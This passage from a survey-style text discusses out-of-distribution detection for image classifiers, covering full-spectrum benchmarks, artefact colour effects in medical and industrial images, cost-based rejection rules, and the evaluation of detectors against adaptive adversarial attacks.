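Full-spectrum evaluation is a test of tolerance. The ID images include the ordinary test images and shifted images of the same classes, while the OOD images show only new classes. A detector loses marks if it scores a blurred dog as more suspicious than a sharp photograph of something unknown. For ImageNet, Adaloglou and colleagues use five common collections of shifted images:

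- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs from Flickr.
- ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur and weather effects.
- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain drawings and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong.

Because the AUROC is an average over pairs of images, the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{full}} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

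Here $w$ is the share of ID images that are shifted. One AUROC on the right compares the ordinary ID images with the OOD images, and the other compares the shifted ID images with the same OOD images. The result therefore depends on how many shifted images the benchmark's designers include.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports both kinds of result for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its own method, RAS, sorts the activations in the layer before the logits by size, replaces each with the average value at that rank across training images, and then computes the energy score. GradNorm uses gradients, and ASH-S removes small activations and scales up the rest. The figures are averages over five OOD datasets.

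| Detector | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.816 | 0.677 |
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| ViM | 0.844 | 0.691 |
| GradNorm | 0.833 | 0.752 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.736 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.703 |
| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.763 |

All eight detectors do worse. Energy starts 2.5 points ahead of MSP and ends one point behind it. If half of the ID images were shifted, energy's AUROC on the shifted half alone would be about 0.49, no better than guessing. The fall is even larger on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version, where energy's AUROC drops from 0.875 to 0.590.

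ASH-S still leads MSP by more than 8 points, but nearly all of that lead comes from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. On NINCO, whose creators checked every image for known objects, ASH-S scores 0.664 and MSP 0.649. On SSB-hard, ASH-S scores slightly lower than MSP.

Much larger models can do better. Adaloglou and colleagues tested a large version of CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, using each shifted collection in turn as the whole ID set. Their detector finds dictionary words that describe clusters of the training images, then checks whether a new image matches those words better than the rest of the dictionary. A sketch of a dog can still match "dog" better than the names of unrelated things. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the AUROC was 0.946 with ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.925 with sketches, 0.889 with corrupted photographs and 0.868 with ImageNet-A. A related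 method, which uses the known class names, did slightly better with sketches (0.931) than with ordinary photographs (0.923).

Sketches may not be much of a shift for CLIP, however, since its training images came from the web and probably included many drawings. Anthony and colleagues excluded such models from their experiments because the training data might have included the test images or similar ones.

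Full-spectrum evaluation also doesn't measure whether the classifier's answer is right. A detector gets full credit for accepting an image from ImageNet-A, even though classifiers tend to get these images wrong. The test is appropriate if the detector's only job is to find new classes, but it can't show that accepting the shifted images is safe.

### Ink on skin photographs

Anthony and colleagues studied how well detectors find sensory changes that affect a model's answers. Dermatologists' photographs sometimes contain ink markings or a colour chart beside the lesion. An image's records usually show a new scanner or hospital, but they don't show ink, so a detector has to find the ink in the image itself. Privacy rules and the cost of collecting medical images also make it impractical to train on every such artefact.

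They used three public collections, removing images with the relevant artefacts from the training data:

| Training images | Task | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 25,266 skin photographs (ISIC) | Malignant or benign | 2,358 with ink and 8,964 with colour charts |
| 5,213 chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Enlarged heart or no findings | 1,282 with an artificial square covering 1% of the image |
| 286 photographs of metal nuts (MVTec-AD) | No defect or one of three defects | 16 with ink |
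| 233 photographs of pills (MVTec-AD) | No defect or one of four defects | 18 with ink |

They built seven benchmarks from these collections and tested 40 detection methods on them in 3,795 settings, with three kinds of network and 25 training runs. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact. The final comparison included only artefacts of a single colour, and only colour charts covering less than 10% of the image, because detectors easily found larger charts whatever their colour.

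With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink looks more like a skin lesion and might be expected to be harder to detect. Most of the other methods also did better on artefacts whose colour resembled the *region of interest*, the part of the image that the classifier needs for its task.

Anthony and colleagues named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

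An artefact's colour counted as similar if its average red, green and blue values were within 90 units of the average for the region of interest. The average lesion colour was (176, 116, 77). Red charts were 81 units away, so they counted as similar, but black charts were 124 units away and did not.

### Is colour really the cause?

Red and black charts might come from different clinics or cameras, so Anthony and colleagues made recoloured copies. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the colour of an average lesion, while preserving the texture. All 17 methods that use the network's internal features still did better on the lesion-coloured charts, by an average of 3.7 points.

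An enlarged heart normally appears as a bright region on a chest X-ray. With classifiers trained on ordinary X-rays, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell by 6.3% on average as the added square went from very bright to very dark. As another control, Anthony and colleagues trained new classifiers on X-rays in which they had darkened the heart to a third of its original brightness. With these classifiers, AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

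These controls make it likely that colour or brightness has a real effect, but its size is less certain. Only 22 skin photographs had red ink and no other colour, compared with 839 for black. Across the 17 feature-based methods, the average gap between similar and dissimilar colours was about 12 points for ink but only 2 for the real colour charts, of which there were many more. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best setting separately for each type of artefact, which is impossible for an unforeseen artefact. In some layers of the network, the Mahalanobis detector detected red ink no better than purple or black.

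Their explanation is that detectors give differences in some directions less weight than others. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 10 in a direction with variance 100 adds only 1 to the score, while a deviation of 3 in a direction with variance 1 adds 9. If changes of colour mainly move an image in high-variance directions, they will add little to the score. Black ink could then look very different from anything in the training images and still get an ordinary score.

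To test this, they measured how well each direction separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours, and found that high-variance directions tended to separate them better (a rank correlation of 0.47). They then used colour charts to identify the five most colour-sensitive directions and removed them from the features, which noticeably narrowed the gap between ink colours for several feature-based methods. This procedure required examples of an artefact in several colours, so it depends on the charts resembling the ink in the relevant way.

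Anthony and colleagues' explanation is probably incomplete. As it predicts, feature-based methods had a larger average gap on the real skin photographs (7.1 points) than methods that use the classifier's final layers (1.5 points). But on recoloured charts, they report a slightly larger gap for the final-layer methods, at about 4.2 points against 3.7. Deep SVDD, which trains a separate model instead of using the classifier, showed a similar bias toward lesion-like colours. The cause may therefore lie partly in the colours of the training images, independent of what the classifier has learned.

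Training on images with randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation was not a reliable fix. Mild variation improved KNN, the detector based on nearby training images, by 4.5 points on red ink and 7.2 on other colours, but made another method, DICE, 7.2 points worse on red ink. Strong variation reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

The classifier's accuracy was 9 points lower on images with black ink than on ordinary ones, and 20 points lower with purple ink. This is a reason to reject inked images, even though ink does not change whether a lesion is malignant or benign. Some of the drop may come from the lesions themselves, if doctors tend to mark difficult cases. Still, the detectors often accepted images on which the classifier was less reliable. Detection and loss of accuracy were only weakly correlated across ink colours (0.39), so the detection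 score was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell.

Anthony and colleagues describe sensory changes as a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no generally accepted point at which an input should be rejected rather than tolerated. They therefore state which artefacts their detectors should find, instead of claiming that every sensory change is OOD.

### How bright is too bright?

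The boundary is hard to draw even in a simple case, the CIFAR-10 photographs that Guérin and colleagues brightened in steps. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-34 classifier at each brightness level and shows which levels a detector would reject under each of three possible limits on the error rate.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Limit of 10% errors | Limit of 25% errors | Limit of 50% errors |
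|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 0.804 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 0.552 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 4 | 0.379 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Nothing in the photographs marks one of these levels as the start of "OOD". Under the cost rule for rejection, an input should be rejected when the probability of a wrong label exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a wrong label. If a wrong label costs ten times as much as a check, rejection should start at a factor of 2. If it costs only twice as much, even a factor of 3 is acceptable. A different network could have a different accuracy at each level, which would move the boundary even if the photographs and the costs stayed the same.

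Guérin and colleagues suggest a similar definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen by the user. The definition is unambiguous once the limit is set, but it applies to sets, not to single images. One of their example photographs, of a cat, gets the right label at all four levels, while another, of a frog, gets the wrong one even before brightening. Rejecting a whole level therefore discards correct answers, and accepting it lets errors through. They study whether a monitor can sort the images one by one as a separate problem, which they call out-of-model-scope detection.

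They also doubt that similarity to the training images provides a natural boundary. Images have so many dimensions that even ordinary test images almost always lie outside the region that the training images enclose. Strictly speaking, only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution.

### When the change in appearance is the defect

The purpose of industrial inspection is to find changes in appearance. A scratched metal nut is still a metal nut, so a full-spectrum evaluation with "metal nut" as a known class would count it as in-distribution. The evaluation would then penalize a detector for rejecting the scratched nut, even though the factory needs it rejected.

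Yang and colleagues call this sensory anomaly detection and describe MVTec-AD as its most popular academic benchmark. The detector treats all normal items as one group and checks for surface differences. An inspection system typically inspects one product on one set of assembly lines, so it encounters little of the variation that a general classifier has to tolerate. It still has to tolerate some changes. If the factory replaces a lamp, every nut will look slightly different, and the detector should not reject them all, because a change in lighting is not a defect in the nuts.

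Anthony and colleagues used the same collection with different labels. Their classifiers identified the type of defect, such as "bent" or "scratch", and were trained on images without ink. Ink was therefore a new type of defect, which they counted as semantic. They counted ink on skin photographs as sensory because the lesion underneath was still either malignant or benign. Ink on a familiar object can therefore belong to either category, depending on what the labels describe.

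They also found that familiar colours were detected better on pills and metal nuts, but this evidence is weak. The nut benchmark had only eight images with blue ink and eight with black. A colour counted as familiar if it was within 42 units of the colour of the nuts, and blue averaged 40.9 units away and black 45.1. KNN's AUROC was 0.71 for blue and 0.37 for black, a surprisingly large difference for two colours at such similar distances. With so few images, some other difference between the two sets could be responsible.

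### Accept, reject or repair

A system can also respond to a change in appearance by trying to undo it. The cost rule extends to this third option. Let $e$ be the probability of a wrong label now and $e'$ the probability after a repair that costs $c_{\text{repair}}$. As before, $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a wrong label, and $c_{\text{reject}}$ is the cost of a person's check. The expected costs are:

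$$\text{accept: } e\,c_{\text{miss}} \qquad \text{reject: } c_{\text{reject}} \qquad \text{repair: } c_{\text{repair}} + e'\,c_{\text{miss}}$$

Suppose that a wrong label counts as a loss of 10 units, a check as 3 and an automatic brightness correction as 0.2. At a brightness factor of 2, accepting the image has an expected loss of about 2.0, so accepting is better than rejecting it for a check. At a factor of 3, the expected loss from accepting is about 4.5, so rejecting is better. If correction brought the error rate at a factor of 3 down to 10%, the expected loss would be only 1.2, and correcting the image would be the best choice. If the error rate were still 35% after correction, the expected loss would be 3.7, and the system should reject the image.

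Whether an image can be repaired depends on how much information has survived. Suppose brightening multiplies each pixel value by 4, up to a maximum of 255. Values of 20 and 50 become 80 and 200, and dividing by 4 restores them. Values of 100 and 200 both become 255, and no later correction can restore the difference. The only real repair may then be to photograph the object again, if it is still there, perhaps after wiping off the ink.

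Guglielmo and Masana corrected the network's internal activity instead of the image. They applied a version of RAS to several layers at once, so that the activations for a corrupted CIFAR-10 image had the same range of values as those for normal images. The classifier became much more accurate under some corruptions, such as changed contrast, but less accurate under others, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

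Sometimes the detector needs repair. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied severe corruptions to images of both known and new classes, as when fog covers everything a camera sees. With ImageNet as ID, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.728, while the Mahalanobis detector's fell from 0.806 to 0.263. The Mahalanobis detector compares images with stored statistics from clean training images, and under corruption those statistics no longer described even the known classes. With CIFAR-100 and a network trained on varied images, the same detector's AUROC fell only from 0.700 to 0.592.

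The DART method updates its reference points as images arrive. It keeps one running average of the features of images it classifies as known and another for those it classifies as new, then scores each image by its relative distance from the two averages. On the corrupted ImageNet data it reached 0.891. This suggests that the corruptions preserved much of the difference between known and new images, and that detectors with fixed reference points had failed to use it.

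DART needs a steady supply of new-class images to learn from. In the main tests they made up half of every batch, although Lee and colleagues report that tracking can work with one image in a hundred after a suitable start. When they mixed five OOD datasets together, the AUROC fell to 0.68. The gain was small on corrupted images from ImageNet-O, a difficult dataset drawn from the same larger collection as ImageNet. DART scored 0.666 there, compared with 0.637 for energy. Part of its success elsewhere may therefore come from differences between datasets that are unrelated to class.

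The conditions for tolerance are easiest to check when developers can foresee the change. They can collect labelled images taken in fog or with the new scanner, measure the error rate and accept such images if the rate is low enough. An artefact that nobody foresaw has no measured error rate, so rejection is safer if a wrong answer would be costly and a person is available to look at the image, as in a clinic. Rejection is less attractive if the fallback is dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway whenever it rains.

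## What changes when someone is trying to fool the system?

If a self-driving car stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the car. Unlike rain, attackers act deliberately, and their goals differ. Karunanayake and colleagues separate attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, which can make it either reject inputs it should accept or accept inputs it should reject. Defending against each of these three kinds of attack is a separate task, but researchers use phrases like "adversarial OOD detection" for all of them. In the table, a "familiar" image shows a class the model was trained to recognize, and a "foreign" image shows one it wasn't.

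| Attack | What the attacker wants | Harm if it works | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | An altered familiar image (a dog) gets a wrong label ("vehicle"), and the detector accepts it | The system acts on a wrong answer | Give the right label or reject the image |
| Smuggling | The detector accepts an altered foreign image (a cat) | The system gives an answer about something it doesn't know | Reject the image |
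| False alarm | The detector rejects an altered familiar image | People waste time on checks, or the system shuts down | Accept the image and label it correctly |

Karunanayake and colleagues use "robust OOD detection" to mean resisting smuggling and false-alarm attacks. They use "unified robustness" to cover both misclassification attacks and unaltered OOD inputs.

Two useless detectors show that these tasks are separate. A detector that rejects everything stops all misclassification and smuggling, but an attacker who wants false alarms gets them without doing anything. A detector that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, but it doesn't stop either of the other two attacks.

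Real detectors can also be more vulnerable to attacks in one direction than in the other. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked detectors in both directions, with CIFAR-10 as ID. The attacks in the table could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six OOD datasets.

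| Detector | False-alarm attack | Smuggling attack |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| PRO-GEN | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| PRO-fDBD | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| ROSS-GEN | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ROSS-fDBD | 0.74 | 0.75 |

GEN and fDBD are basic scores, like MSP. GEN measures how spread out the class probabilities are, and fDBD estimates how close an image is to the boundary between classes. PRO and ROSS are add-ons to such scores. PRO slightly alters each image to make the model less confident before scoring it. ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues propose, scores many noisy copies of the image.

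PRO performs about as well as ROSS against false-alarm attacks but worse than guessing against smuggling, so testing it only against false-alarm attacks would hide this weakness. Stoica and colleagues attribute the difference to PRO pushing scores in only one direction, which incidentally protects against one kind of attack but not the other.

A detector can also be much better at finding altered images than at finding new classes. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of only 0.67 on new classes. Lorenz and colleagues tested the same kind of detector and network on familiar images that a strong attack had altered, and the detector reached 0.9995.

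### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the usual options. The attacker may want the model to give any wrong label or a particular one. A *white-box* attacker has full access to the model, while a *black-box* attacker can only query it or practise on a substitute. Most studies limit the overall size of the change to the image, but some allow changes to only a few pixels, and others allow visible changes such as shadows or raindrops.

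When a system has a detector, it also matters whether the attacker knows about it. A *non-adaptive* attack targets only the classifier, while an *adaptive* attack targets the classifier and detector together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) adds an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the detector's type and how it was trained but doesn't have a copy of it.

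Carlini and Wagner regard the non-adaptive attack as the weakest threat, one that any detector should handle easily. A detector that fails against this attack will also fail against stronger ones. Success against it is little evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

### Why an average over attacks doesn't measure security

Average performance on a fixed set of attacks predicts future security only if attackers keep using those attacks in the same proportions. Unlike fog, attackers adapt and will use whichever attack works best.

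The difference is between an average and a maximum. If $A_1, \ldots, A_m$ are the attacks in a test and $x$ is an image, the test measures the first quantity below, but security depends on the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{A_i(x)\text{ succeeds}\}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{x+\delta\text{ succeeds}\}\right]$$

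Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and every attack in the test stays within the limit $\varepsilon$. The right side counts an image as a failure if any change within $\varepsilon$ would succeed, including changes nobody has tried.

The study of 16 detectors by Lorenz and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. They used four non-adaptive attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and each attack fooled the classifier on at least 93% of images. PGD and FGSM could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, while DeepFool searched for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Masked PGD could make changes of any size within a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, so the result is visible. The table gives AUROCs for telling altered images from ordinary ones. The average and minimum are calculated from the study's figures.

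| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| KNN | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The Mahalanobis detector has the best average of all 16 detectors, but it does no better than guessing when an attacker switches from PGD to DeepFool. Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

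The energy score's AUROC of 0.001 against PGD means that it rated nearly every altered image as more normal than nearly every ordinary one. This is probably because PGD makes the classifier very confident in a wrong label, and the energy score rates an image as more normal when the classifier strongly supports a known class. Reversing the score to reject images that look too normal would raise the AUROC against PGD to 0.999, but the reversed score would get 0.36 against DeepFool.

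Lorenz and colleagues call all 16 detectors inadequate, though they credit the two Mahalanobis detectors with partial success. They see a basic conflict between the two fields, as detectors do well on natural or adversarial shifts but rarely on both.

### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

Carlini and Wagner made the case for adaptive testing after researchers had failed to build classifiers that resisted attack and had turned to detecting the attacks instead. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Six were much less effective than previously believed, even against a non-adaptive attack. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, all ten failed. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

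Two similar detectors each used a network trained on examples to recognize adversarial images. On MNIST, they caught at least 98% of new images from a non-adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time, though they had to alter the images slightly more. The average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. On CIFAR-10, even before the attacker adapted, the detectors caught 70% of the altered images only by also rejecting 40% of the ordinary ones.

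Keeping a detector secret did not reliably protect it. Carlini and Wagner also fooled the detectors without access to the trained versions, because images that fool a substitute detector often fool the original.

They concluded that the detectors relied on properties of particular attacks rather than ones that every adversarial image must have. They also warned that an adaptive evaluation can be too weak, because the most obvious way of targeting a detector often made it look far more robust than it was.

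Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that researchers had proposed hundreds of defences against small perturbations, but only a handful had lived up to their claims. Weak attacks often miss adversarial images that exist, which makes a vulnerable network look robust. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore proposed a way to test the attacks themselves.

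Researchers disagree about how much adaptive testing an OOD detector needs. Carlini and Wagner consider it a first step for any serious defence. Lorenz and colleagues put it last in a four-level plan, after strong standard attacks, larger datasets and countermeasures, and don't think it should be the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. They ask only that every new detector pass through the first level. That minimum is reasonable for a detector that looks for new species in a trusted archive, but not for one that screens uploads from strangers.

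### A good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though the detector doesn't have to work out what the image originally showed.

The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one function $f$, which outputs either a label or a rejection, written $\bot$. Its robust error at distance $\varepsilon$ is

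$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right]$$

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the system succeeds only if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A system that rejects everything fails the first condition.

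Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

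Suppose that the original system succeeds on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and that the attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search in step 2 will always find something, because $x$ itself is within reach and the system accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

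The system never gives a wrong label to an image it accepts within that distance of $x$, so the label of $x'$ must be correct. The new classifier's error at distance $\varepsilon/2$ is no higher than the original system's error at distance $\varepsilon$.

To see the halving on a number line, suppose that a dog photograph sits at 0. The system labels everything from −1 to 1 "dog" and everything beyond 5 "vehicle", and it rejects whatever lies between. With $\varepsilon = 4$, it is robust on this photograph. If an attacker moves the photograph to 2, the system rejects it, but the new classifier searches from 0 to 4 and the only label it finds is "dog". If the attacker moves it to 4, the system still rejects it, but the new classifier searches from 2 to 6 and wrongly labels it "vehicle". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

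Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. If the detector accepted an altered image of a dog as "vehicle", every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one would be labelled "vehicle", including the point halfway back to the original. But that point is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, so the robust classifier labels it "dog". This construction has a drawback that the first doesn't, because the detector may reject ordinary images on which the classifier was accurate but not robust.

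### What the proof means for claims about detectors

A paper might claim that its detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images when attackers can change each colour value by 8 steps out of 255. If so, Tramèr's theorem implies that there is a classifier that is robust on 90% of images at 4 steps. The best classifier at the time managed about 79% without extra training data. Readers would have regarded a claim of 90% for a classifier as a breakthrough and examined it closely, so they should be equally sceptical of the detector.

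Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence, though none of the papers mentioned this. Later attacks completely broke many of the 14.

The main objection is that nobody could run the implied classifier. It would have to search every image within a given distance of the input, which is intractable for a neural network, so a practical detector might exist where no practical classifier does. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust even with unlimited computation. The evidence suggests that the amount of training data limits robustness, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. This makes large claims about detectors implausible but doesn't refute them, because someone could still discover how to use more computation to improve robustness.

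The theorem is also narrower than its title may suggest. It covers misclassification attacks but not smuggling attacks, because its definition of robust error includes only images that start out familiar. And it applies only to detectors that withstand every change within the limit. A detector may really catch 95% of the images from one non-adaptive attack, but this implies nothing about classifiers because all the other changes remain untested.

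### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an existing classifier. The first is a version of the energy score. The second estimates how small a change inside the network would tip the prediction towards another class, and the third measures how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. For each image, the detector gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual.

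Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet classifiers. They used ten non-adaptive misclassification attacks, most with a perturbation limit of 4/255. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four classifiers, but it led the runner-up by only 0.5 to 1.7 points.

| Classifier | TriScore's AUROC | Best other detector | TriScore's false-alarm rate at 95% detection |
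|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.621 | 0.604 | 89% |
| RegNet | 0.720 | 0.711 | 71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.631 | 0.620 | 84% |
| Swin-T | 0.659 | 0.654 | 80% |

These false-alarm rates are too high for deployment, but TriScore never does very badly, whereas each of the other detectors drops below 0.60 on at least one classifier. On ordinary datasets of new classes, however, seven of the 15 other detectors have a higher average AUROC than TriScore.

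In an appendix, Gursoy and Mansard assumed an attacker who knows everything about TriScore and is held to the same limit of 4 steps. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and counted how often an altered image was both misclassified and undetected.

| Classifier | Attacker ignores TriScore | Attacker targets TriScore too |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 96% |
| RegNet | 45% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 87% |
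| Swin-T | 16% | 99% |

Swin-T looked like the safest classifier in the non-adaptive test but was the most vulnerable to an informed attacker, so a developer who expected such attacks and relied on the non-adaptive figures would have chosen the worst of the classifiers tested.

The appendix also shows how a weak evaluation can mislead. The attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, and success on RegNet ranged from 15% to 97% depending on the balance between these goals. Had Gursoy and Mansard tried only the least effective balance, TriScore would have seemed robust to adaptive attacks. They tried several, reported the strongest, and limited their claim of robustness to the non-adaptive setting. The altered images also evaded MSP, energy and three other detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those detectors.

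ROSS takes a different approach. It adds random noise to an image 25 times, computes an existing score for each copy and takes the median, then adds a bonus if the image looks familiar and its scores hardly vary. Noise makes small alterations matter less, but it also obscures the image. Stoica and colleagues measured this trade-off for ROSS-GEN on CIFAR-10, using a smuggling attack with a limit of 8 steps:

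| Amount of noise | AUROC without an attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 (their choice) | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

At the chosen setting, ROSS performs about 6 points worse without an attack than it does at the lowest noise level, but its performance under attack rises from far below chance to slightly above it. With fDBD as the underlying score, ROSS reaches 0.59 under the same attack.

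These attacks targeted the underlying score, not ROSS itself. When Stoica and colleagues targeted ROSS, at a limit of 4 steps, the attack was less successful and the AUROC was about 3 points higher. This may be because the underlying score gives an attacker clearer guidance than the noisy one, as they argue. An attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the more successful attack. A stronger adaptive attack may also exist, so the reported figures are an upper limit on ROSS's security.

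*Adversarial training* changes the classifier itself by including attacked images in the training data. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) combines it with a method that keeps training stable. The resulting detector, SaGD, scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in feature space. It doesn't need the extra collections of outlier images that two earlier adversarially trained detectors, ATOM and ATD, rely on. The AUROCs below are averages over six OOD datasets and six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks limited to 8 steps.

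| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ATD | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| SaGD | 0.95 | 0.88 |

These figures are much higher than those for ROSS at the same limit, but the attacks differ, so the results aren't comparable. The attacks on SaGD also seem to have been weak. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its AUROC was 0.873 without an attack and 0.881 under PGD, and it was also slightly higher under three of the other four attacks. An attacker can always submit the image unchanged, so a well-aimed attack can't improve the detector's performance. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers, whereas SaGD accepts or rejects an input based on a distance.

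Training against one attack may not protect against others. Li, Chang and Chen trained on PGD images alone and reached an AUROC of 0.95 against PGD, but they caution that such protection may not generalize well. They chose another attack for their training images because it generalized better.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of a given image, rather than searching for attacks. Tramèr points out that rejecting an image whenever the proof fails gives a practical version of the detector in the reverse theorem. The proof sometimes fails even when the label is stable, so this detector rejects more ordinary images than necessary.

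If the classifier is robust on a dog photograph within $\varepsilon/2$, the detector won't accept any version of the photograph within $\varepsilon$ under another label. This holds even for attacks not yet invented and for attackers who know everything about the system. Tramèr cites a certified detector for CIFAR-10 by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, whose provable error was within 3% of what the theorem predicts from the best certified classifier of the time. The option to reject had therefore added little beyond the factor of two in distance.

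The guarantee covers only changes of up to $\varepsilon$, by the measure of distance used in the proof. A sticker, a shadow or a slight rotation may be a large change by that measure. The guarantee also applies only to misclassification, and even there it shows only that small changes to a photograph of a cat won't alter the label, which may be "dog" throughout. Protecting against smuggling requires a separate proof that the detector rejects every image within $\varepsilon$ of the foreign one, and protecting against false alarms requires a proof that it accepts every image within $\varepsilon$ of a familiar one.

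ROSS and TriScore offer no such proofs. Their evidence consists of attacks that failed, or in TriScore's adaptive test, attacks that succeeded.

### Should the altered dog be rejected?

Li, Chang and Chen argue that an imperceptibly altered photograph of a dog is still in-distribution and that a detector should accept it. They say earlier methods caused needless alarms by treating such images as OOD. A test based on this view counts rejecting the image as an error. Lorenz and colleagues, like Gursoy and Mansard, test whether detectors can flag altered images, so they count rejection as correct. The Mahalanobis detector's score of 0.9995 against PGD is therefore nearly perfect by their standard and an almost complete failure by Li, Chang and Chen's.

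Tramèr's definition of robust error permits a system to label an altered image correctly or reject it, but not to accept it under a wrong label. This seems the right minimum for a system that mainly needs correct answers, and the choice between labelling and rejecting can depend on cost. If a wrong label costs ten times as much as having a person check the image, the cost rule favours rejection for an ordinary classifier, which mislabels nearly all altered images under a strong attack. A robust classifier that mislabelled only 5% of them should answer instead.

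Rejecting images simply because they have been altered also lets an attacker overwhelm the human reviewers. Each alteration that the detector notices is a successful false-alarm attack, so the attacker only has to alter enough images. A robust classifier prevents this, and so does having enough reviewers.

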